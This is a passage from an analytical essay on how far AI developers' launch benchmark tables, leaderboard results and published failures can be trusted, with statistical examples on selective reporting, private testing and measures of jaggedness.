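5. **Can independent people use it?** Answer.AI learned more from 20 tasks than anyone could from Cognition's video. For a service that runs on the company's own computers, testers also need processing logs and staffing records, since hidden workers can make an app like Nate pass every test that a customer could think of.

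## Judging a developer's launch results

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model with its rivals on a dozen or so benchmarks. This is more informative than a product demonstration, because every percentage reflects failures as well as successes. But the company chooses what to include, so the table can be flattering even if every score in it is accurate.

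### The choices behind a launch table

A developer makes at least eight choices:

- Which benchmarks to show. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Some developers also write their own tests. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, give the example of BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic built and then used to evaluate its model Claude Fable 5.
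- Which part of a benchmark to use, such as only the questions without images.
- Which rival models to include. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's year-old scores for the original GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had scores for both.
- Which prompts to use. OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o, which had reasoned step by step before answering, next to scores for rivals that had not. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.
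- Which tools and software to give the model. In scores that R&D World (2026) compiled for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5's 83.4% came from a run with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.
- How much computing effort to allow for each question.
- How many attempts to allow at each task.
- Which of several privately tested versions to report.

Outsiders who rerun a benchmark sometimes get much lower scores. Reiter (2025) describes Alejandro Cuadron's rerun of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but ruled out comparisons with other systems. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite researchers who measured 65.2% for Gemini on MMLU, where Google had reported 71.8%. An outsider may also get a low score by using the model less skilfully, so such a gap doesn't prove that the developer did anything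 wrong.

A flawed comparison can still lead to the right conclusion. Chan, who had used all the models, thought that Claude 3 Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 available when Opus came out. He also writes that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, and that the headline is usually the misleading part.

Developers may prefer a low score when the ability being tested is dangerous. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 would help people plan a biological weapon. According to Chan, the model improved experts' results on all five parts of the task, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, which sets a stricter standard for each, and reported no significant effect. Readers of such results should check for choices that make the model look weak.

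### What developers' choice of benchmarks shows

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Twenty-seven of the releases came with no benchmark.

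Readers often can't compare two new models from their announcements. The most widely used benchmark, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two randomly picked announcements would both include it about 22% of the time.

Developers also label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or under skills for AI agents, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Two companies' "reasoning" results may therefore come from different tests.

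In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' documented scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They found scores for only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 scores per configuration. In data from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, 64.2% of the pairs had scores, but the data covered only 14 benchmarks.

A score can be missing for reasons other than a poor result. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents that come with many releases, so some of the missing scores may be there. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for the year's earlier releases. Developers also drop tests that their models have mastered, and a model that only reads text can't be tested on image understanding.

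Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their counts show that developers could easily do this, since almost any good model will lead on some of 231 benchmarks. To find out whether developers hid bad results, someone would have to run the models on the benchmarks the announcements left out.

### Llama 4 and private testing on a leaderboard

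Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested in early 2025, before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

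Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for a leaderboard, according to Surge AI's blog. When asked the time, that version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the scores Meta advertised.

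*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the benefit of private testing by submitting pairs of models to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

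LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer benefits from this noise when it can publish the higher score. With margins of about ±21 points, keeping the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points to the published score on average.

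The two sides disagree most about how large the benefit can become. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulated figures that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

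LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is more believable because its simulation started from real votes, but it leaves out real differences between versions. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. That is reasonable if the developer releases the version it tested and if voters like the same things as the people who will use the model. The tuned version of Maverick gives reason to doubt both conditions.

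LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, but this policy mostly helps companies with many versions to test. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from the winner's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every private score, which would also show readers how many versions were tested.

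### How much private testing a lead can withstand

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested. In their September 2026 audit, Yang and Chen therefore calculated how many private versions there could have been before selection became a plausible explanation for a model's lead. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a model and the one ranked just below it, and divide the gap between their scores by the gap's standard error. The result is called z.
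2. Assume that the leader's developer privately tested k versions, that none of them is truly better than the rival, and that the scores of any two versions have at least a certain correlation.
3. Calculate the lead that the best of these k versions would exceed by luck only 5% of the time.
4. Raise k until the real lead no longer exceeds that threshold, then repeat the calculation for other correlations.

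The result is a curve rather than a single verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a lead holds up against as many as 17 private versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not against 27.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on an older edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tested only one version. A typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error (median z = 0.17).

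Only three leads passed this first test. The third-placed model's lead would no longer be supported if the developer had tested three or more versions. The first-placed model's lead, with a z of 2.61, holds up only if the private versions were very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 under a stricter calculation. A lead on the newer edition of the leaderboard, with a z of 3.01, held up under every adjustment shown.

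When a lead fails the test, Yang and Chen call it "not margin-certified". This means that, under the stated assumptions, the lead is too small to show that any of the developer's versions is better than the rival. It does not mean that the two models are equally good, that the developer tested anything in private or that anyone cheated. A lead that passes is evidence that at least one of the developer's versions is better than the rival, though not necessarily the published one.

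Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to have similar scores, so the figure of 391 out of 394 is not as bad as it sounds. The first model may still be reliably better than the fiftieth. The method assumes that the developer chose from a fixed set of versions. It does not cover a developer who uses each benchmark result to design the next version, which could inflate a score further.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

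In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. OpenAI had let o3 use a very large amount of computing power for this result. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested it and got a score of about 10%.

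The difference between 25% and 10% is too large to be due to chance. The standard error is about 3 points for a 25% score on 180 problems and about 2 points for a 10% score on 290. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the test had 180 problems and the version Epoch used had 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

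OpenAI's December chart showed a score of 25% and a lower one that roughly matched Epoch AI's later result of 10%, but most people remembered the 25%. That figure described what OpenAI could achieve with an unreleased model and a lot of computing power, so the 10% was a better guide for customers.

Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept this secret until the o3 announcement. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its model on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

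The secrecy gave people a good reason to distrust the 25% score until someone else had tested the model, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The different models and computing allowances could explain the gap without any cheating.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers report?

If developers tune their models for certain benchmarks, or publish only their good results, models should look stronger on the benchmarks that developers report than on the others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this. They first put models and benchmarks on a common scale with this formula:

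expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

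The team estimated the models' capabilities separately from two groups of benchmarks, all from 2024 or later so that the groups would be similarly difficult. At least one of eight major developers had published a score for each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none of the eight had published a score for any of the ten in the second.

Ho and colleagues estimated that models were 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks. To see whether this could be chance, they split the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference for each split. The difference was at least as large in 10% to 37% of the random splits, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers tune for benchmarks or report them selectively.

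A difference of 0.12 units still represents about two and a half months of progress, and the test could easily have missed a larger one. Judging by the published p-values, which average 0.22, the true difference would have needed to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so selective reporting could have changed which model ranked first without the test detecting it.

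Some kinds of tuning would not show up, because the formula depends only on the difference between C and D. If developers raised every model's performance on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would treat the benchmark as easier and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged.

The test is also poorly suited to finding omissions from a single launch table, because it counts a benchmark as reported if one developer published one score for it, even if the other seven left out bad results. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those tested, funded the study and employs two of its five authors, but the team published its code. The result is good evidence against very large and uneven inflation of scores, but not against the smaller differences in inflation that can decide who leads a launch table.

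### Checking the Claude Fable 5.2 launch

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a table of fourteen benchmarks. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, puts the first post at 19:04 UTC. Fifty-one minutes later, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "nothing short of impressive", which left very little time to check them. Readers with more time can start by checking which product each score belongs to.

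Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers two products built on the same model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Two releases earlier, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because Fable's safeguards sometimes handed a task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. Someone who plans to use Fable should therefore look for a score measured on Fable with its safeguards on.

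Safeguards can also distort a comparison with an older model. The launch table for Fable 5.1 lists a score of 31.4% for the new model on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 17.1% for Fable 5. But Vellum notes that Fable 5 got a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. If they intervened on 45% of the tasks and Fable 5 solved 31.4% of the rest, it would have scored about 17% overall, so fewer interventions could explain the whole improvement. The reader needs the intervention rate to know how much the model itself improved.

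Readers can also check how much computing effort the results took. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an independent run at the highest setting, which averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model wrote 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median for comparable models. Anthropic cut the price per token by 20%, but this setting may still cost users far more per task than a rival model would. They can't count on the same scores at a cheaper setting.

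The independent run also guards against a favorable choice of benchmarks and rivals, because Artificial Analysis chose the tests and ran the same index on other companies' models. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models with a score of 65, against a median of 40, which supports the claim that it was among the best models available. Anthropic's table compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A reader would need the newer model's score before concluding that Anthropic is ahead.

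A small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. In the second half of August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 everyday tests on the leading models each day, and the top three often changed places from one day to the next. Faulty tasks are another reason to give little weight to a lead of one or two points. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent checked 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the rankings and raised average performance on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. Some of the flags were probably wrong, since about 73% of the findings clearly held up in a small sample checked by hand.

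A reader can look for omissions by comparing the fourteen benchmarks with those in the Fable 5.1 table from two months earlier. If Anthropic dropped a benchmark, the new model's technical documentation or an independent tester may report the score. A score lower than Fable 5.1's would be worth knowing about, while a score near 100% would explain why Anthropic left the benchmark out.

The announcement also lists achievements that are not benchmark scores. During testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are existence claims about very advanced work, so to estimate how often the model would succeed on similar problems, a reader would need to know how many such problems Anthropic's testers gave it. For ordinary work, Chan suggests keeping a set of problems from one's own job that current models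 cannot solve, and trying each new release on them. Such a set is filtered against the older models, so it can show whether a new model has improved, but not how often it will succeed on the job as a whole.

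## Combining selected failures and selected successes: do the biases cancel?

A developer's launch table and a forum full of chatbot blunders are biased in opposite directions, but taking a midpoint between them can give a fair idea of a system's average ability only under conditions that rarely hold. The midpoint is also a poor guide to jaggedness, which depends on how widely ability varies across tasks, because failure hunters and developers both report extremes.

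### The average and the spread

Suppose a system's success rates on thousands of tasks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Failure hunters report only the worst 5% of tasks, those below about 54%, and the developer reports only the best 5%, those above about 86%. The tasks beyond each cut-off are on average 2.06 standard deviations from the mean, so the system's success rate averages about 49% on the tasks the failure hunters report and about 91% on those the developer reports.

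| What a reader sees | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70% | 10 points |
| Only the worst 5% | 49% | 4 points |
| Only the best 5% | 91% | 4 points |
| Both groups, in equal numbers | 70% | 21 points |
| Three failures for every success | 60% | 18 points |

With equal numbers of selected failures and successes, the errors in the average cancel exactly, but the spread looks twice as large as it is. The reader sees no task between 54% and 86%, although 90% of the tasks are in that range. Someone who sees only the failures or only the successes underestimates the spread instead, and thinks the system is consistently mediocre or consistently excellent.

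Research on publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, has found a similar pattern. In *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, Hönekopp and Linden (2022) simulated more than a million reviews of psychology experiments. In some, publication was guaranteed only for significant results in the expected direction, and in others for significant results in either direction. One-sided selection distorted the average effect more than two-sided selection did, and usually made the results look too consistent. Two-sided selection usually made the effect look more variable than it was, especially when the true average effect was zero.

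The errors in their estimates of variability were mostly small or moderate, and smaller than the errors in the average. But even their strictest journals published a fifth of the non-significant results, whereas the readers in the example see none of the middle 90% of tasks.

The example also gives the right average only because its distribution is symmetrical. Success rates on individual benchmark questions tend to follow the U-shaped curve described earlier. If a system with a 70% average followed that curve, it would average about 2% on its worst 5% of questions and almost exactly 100% on its best 5%. A reader who saw equal numbers of each would estimate the average at 51%, 19 points too low, even though both sides had selected equally strictly.

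### When an even system looks jagged

Now suppose the system has exactly a 70% chance of success on every task, so its ability is not uneven. Someone runs each of 1,000 tasks once, and the system succeeds at about 700 and fails at about 300. Failure hunters publish the failures and the developer publishes the successes. The two lists differ only by chance, and the system would succeed at about 70% of the tasks on either list if someone ran them again. But readers may think the lists show what the system can and can't do, and look for an explanation of the difference.

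More runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 20 runs per task, chance alone gives the even system's measured success rates a standard deviation of about 10 points. Its worst 5% of tasks would average about 48% and its best 5% about 89%, almost the same as in the first example, where the differences between tasks were real. To tell the two systems apart, a reader needs fresh runs of the selected tasks. The even system would score about 70% on both groups, and the uneven one about 49% and 91% again.

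### Conditions for cancellation

Even on average, the two biases would cancel only if failure hunters and developers selected from the same tasks, tested the same models at the same time, reached the same audience and selected equally strongly.

Failure hunters and developers seldom use the same tasks. Hunters try letter counting and trick questions, while developers report results on contest mathematics and software repair. Averaging a model's scores on spelling puzzles and a mathematics contest doesn't measure how well it does on either, or how well it drafts a contract.

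The failures and successes also usually come from different models and dates. Bowman points out that papers on failures come out long after the models they study, so a broad literature review will set the successes of the best current systems beside the weaknesses of the best earlier ones. Readers who don't notice the difference in dates may think the old weaknesses are severe enough to cast doubt on the new successes.

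The SQuAD results described earlier show how large the effect can be. One set of distracting sentences lowered the score of the best 2017 model by 42 points and that of XLNet, from 2019, by only 20. A reviewer who compared XLNet's score of 89 on ordinary passages with the older model's 39 on the altered ones would report a gap of 50 points, wider than the gap for either model.

The same thing happens in the normal-distribution example if the failures come from an older model that averages 50%. The older model's worst 5% of tasks average about 29%, and the new model's best 5% average about 91%. With equal numbers of each, the reader sees an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 31 points. That average is 10 points below the new model's true average, and the standard deviation is about three times the true value for either model.

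Selected failures and selected successes also reach different audiences. If half the public sees only the failures and the other half only the successes, the average belief may be an accurate 70%, but everyone is wrong by about 21 points. A company that takes advice from one of these people is not helped by someone else's opposite error.

People who see both selected failures and selected successes may still combine them badly. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Readers with this expectation will treat a spelling mistake as evidence about the system's legal work, or a mathematics prize as evidence about its spelling.

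*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to different mixtures of success and failure. The study showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

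Average bids were similar whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents). The team had expected easy-task errors, the kind that failure hunters like to publish, to do more damage. They designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. In a separate questionnaire, easy-task errors lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than hard-task errors did.

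The bids also changed less than the tool's record would justify. If the tool was equally accurate on the new tasks, the chance to use it was worth about 45 cents after one error in ten attempts and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted that the record showed how well the tool would work for them. But most readers of a viral post see less evidence than these participants, who saw all ten attempts and a summary of the results.

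Equal strength is the hardest condition to check. The two sides' reports must be similar in number and similarly extreme. If hunters reported only the worst 1% of tasks while the developer still reported the best 5%, an equal number of reports from each side would average 67% instead of 70%. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how many tasks each side had tried, and usually neither side reports this.

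### The case for partial cancellation

Both pressures act on the same questions in one important case, when developers choose to advertise scores on benchmarks that were filtered against models. Among the benchmarks in developers' 2025 announcements, Baack and colleagues ranked MMLU-Pro fourth in popularity, SimpleQA eighth and Humanity's Last Exam ninth.

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) started from the older MMLU exam, removed 5,886 questions that more than four of its test models had answered correctly, and added more wrong options to make guessing harder. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, that were collected adversarially against GPT-4's responses. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so the company was filtering against its own model. Later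 OpenAI models that shared GPT-4's gaps would have been at a disadvantage on the test.

When a developer advertises its model's score on one of these benchmarks, the filtering lowers the score, while the developer's choices about how to run the test and which result to report can raise it. The two effects are unlikely to be the same size. In the earlier calculations, filtering could halve the score of a model that averaged 60%, while picking the best of ten runs added about 2 points. Filtering lowers the score less for a newer model that was not used in the filter, and a developer can gain more by allowing extra computing effort. The effects could therefore balance by chance for a particular model, but readers cannot tell from the published score whether they do.

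Filtered tests can also make models' abilities look more uneven than they are. Models' early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were lower than their MMLU scores partly because that exam excluded questions that models could answer, so a chart combining the two would exaggerate the difference in ability.

Repairs are another reason to expect some cancellation. Developers can fix published failures, so hunting for failures can improve later models. Suppose the developer in the first example fixes every task in the worst 5%, raising their average from 49% to 70%. Retesting the published failures will show a gain of 21 points, but the average over all tasks rises by only about 1 point, and the true standard deviation falls from 10 points to about 9. The old list now understates the system's ability, and the retest overstates its overall improvement.

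Economists have a more general argument that the truth will come out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant facts, as courts assume when they hear both sides. It assumes that each party's information can be verified. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. For example, if a system succeeds 70% of the time, the developer gains by proving it when the public believes the rate is 60%, and critics gain by proving it when the public believes the rate is 80%.

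But critics can prove their case only if they have a representative set of results, and developers usually keep their test logs private. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although strongly opposed interests can partly compensate. A sophisticated reader would ask why a developer had left a common benchmark out of its table, but many readers would not notice the omission.

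The strongest evidence for cancellation comes from a simulation of scientific publishing. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (de Winter and Happee, 2013) simulated many teams measuring the same effect, whose true size was 0.3. A team published only if its result differed significantly from the average of all results published so far. If that average was too high, low results were more likely to be published, and vice versa, so the average soon settled close to the true size. After 40 publications, it was more accurate than the average of 40 unselected studies. Without selection, it took 68 studies to reach the same accuracy.

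*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes something like this in research, the "Proteus phenomenon", in which the first study of a question finds a huge effect, the next strongly contradicts it, and later ones fall in between. AI news may follow a similar pattern when a spectacular failure follows a spectacular launch.

The simulated teams, however, had to run an average of 704 studies to produce those 40 publications, and averaging all 704 would have given an estimate about three times as accurate. Selective publication also works only if everyone tests against the current consensus. When the teams instead published any result that differed significantly from zero, the published average stayed about 0.1 too high. De Winter and Happee doubt that science corrects itself reliably enough in many fields, and they do not recommend selective publication.

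van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reran the simulation and looked at the spread. Every team was measuring the same effect, so the true effect did not vary at all. Yet a standard analysis of the selected publications suggested that it varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.29, nearly as large as the effect itself. van Assen and colleagues warn that such an artefact "may lead entire fields astray", because researchers will look for reasons why the effect is strong in one study and weak in another. Someone who theorises about why an AI system passes one selected task and fails another could make the same mistake.

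### How selection can hide unevenness

Combining selected failures with selected successes makes a system look more uneven than it is when both are extremes picked from the full range of tasks. If both come from only a few subjects, the system can look more even than it is.

Baack and colleagues classified 13 of the 15 most popular benchmarks in 2025 announcements as testing mathematics or coding, at least in part. Humanity's Last Exam, which is known for its breadth, is 41% mathematics. Many failure papers also concentrate on reasoning problems, such as school mathematics and logic puzzles. Answers in these subjects are easy to check, which is useful both for showing successes and for documenting failures.

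Suppose mathematics and coding make up a tenth of all the tasks people might give a system. Its success rates average 80% on these tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 60% on all others, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If failure hunters report tasks from the worst 5% in mathematics and coding, and the developer reports an equal number from the best 5%, readers see an average of 80% and a standard deviation of about 10 points. The true figures for all tasks are 62% and 20 points. The reported spread is about twice the true spread within mathematics and coding, but only half the spread across all tasks.

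Nobody knows whether real systems are this much weaker outside the popular subjects, but there is good evidence that most tests don't cover those other subjects. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. The table gives their figures for three neglected fields where most of the work is digital.

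| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Agents could attempt much of this work, so physical demands don't fully explain the lack of tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. If AI developers also find it easier to train models on such tasks, models may be weaker in the untested fields. This is plausible, but the study counted tests and did not measure how well agents would do in those fields.

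Coverage depends on how one counts. Wang and colleagues found that the 43 benchmarks touched 85% of the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, such as getting information or coordinating other people's work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 452 public benchmarks covered only 24 of the 41 (59%), missing 17 physical and managerial activities. Wang and colleagues let a single task count toward several activities, and a digital task could count toward an activity that people often do physically. They counted an activity as covered if at least one task touched it, which is far from enough to estimate how well a system does it.

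### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. Morris and colleagues first convert each of a model's scores into human terms:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. A chart of the z values for a set of tasks is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

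J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

Here z̄ is the average of the z values. J is 0 for a model that is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same margin on every task. J is highest for a model whose z is 3 on half the tasks and −3 on the other half, and it then equals the limit, here 3. The change in J from one model to the next, ΔJ, is meant to show whether models are becoming smoother.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two benchmarks, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

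| Model | z on AIME 2025 | z on ARC-AGI-1 | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between their scores. It fell by 0.6 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the contest. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research.

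J depends so heavily on the choice of tasks that anyone who controls that choice can make the same model look perfectly smooth or very jagged. Replacing ARC-AGI-1 with a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 3 Pro also had a z of 2.29 would lower the model's J from 0.91 to 0. If a failure hunter instead added to the original set one task on which the model had a z of −3, J would rise to 2.19.

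Hunters could easily supply a −3, because z measures a model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations. Suppose people count the letters in a word correctly 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model that is right 89% of the time is 5 standard deviations below them, so it gets the lowest possible value, −3, even though it usually succeeds. J also gives this task as much weight as one that people do every day at work.

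The limit can also hide unevenness. If a model is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another, both count as 3. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme results. It would work for an otherwise ordinary list with a few extreme tasks, but not for a list made up entirely of extremes.

J also depends on the choice of human comparison group. The AIME average comes from students who did well enough in earlier contests to qualify, and Morris and colleagues treat it as an expert baseline. Most adults would score close to zero. Measured against them, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 on AIME, and J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

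The choice of tasks distorts a profile less than it distorts the index, because adding or removing a task leaves the z values of the others unchanged. A reader can also see that a profile has no bar for legal work, which isn't visible from J. But a bar is still too low if its benchmark was filtered against the model, and too high if the developer reported the best of several runs.

ΔJ is more reliable if both models attempt the same tasks, but not if someone chose the tasks because the older model did unusually well or badly on them. Regression toward the mean will then tend to bring the next model's results closer together even if nothing has improved. For the even system run once per task, J would be high on the selected hits and misses and would drop sharply on a rerun. Repairing known weaknesses can have a similar effect. ARC-AGI-1 was a well-known weakness of language models, so a large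 gain on it is weak evidence that their less famous weaknesses have shrunk too.

Morris and colleagues also distinguish benchmarked jaggedness from perceived jaggedness, the unevenness that users experience. The two can differ because people vary in how well they write prompts, or because the benchmarks don't represent users' real tasks. The selected successes and failures that people read about probably affect their perceptions too, though the proposal doesn't discuss this.

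*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a mathematical reason why users may meet weaknesses more often than a benchmark suggests. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports, where long spans are dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. An evaluation that counts every span once uses the 5-metre average, and so makes the bridge look safer than it is for the person crossing.

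Adding supports so that every span is half as long makes the whole bridge safer, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. Likewise, a better model can make fewer errors everywhere and still seem just as uneven to its users. This comparison assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. Users who learn where a model is weak can avoid those tasks, while failure hunters look for them, so the two groups will have very different impressions of the same model.

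The best protection for any of these measures is to fix the list of tasks before seeing how the model does on them. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, can be as short as ten or twenty categories, but a score on one of them may be a poor guide to performance in practical work. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them, and shortening it means selecting again. A list of what people use AI for is the most relevant to the economy, but it changes over time and leaves out work that people don't yet give to AI, perhaps because they have read that AI fails at it.

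## Correcting for selection: reweighting and representative sampling

Fixing the list of tasks in advance helps only with tests that nobody has run yet. Most published scores come from tests whose makers chose the questions in some other way. Analysts can correct some of these scores only if the makers kept enough information about the questions they removed.

### Restoring the original mix of difficulty

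An average score depends on how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty and on how many items the test has at each level. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, write this as a sum over the levels h:

overall score = Σ (share of items at level h) × (success rate at level h)

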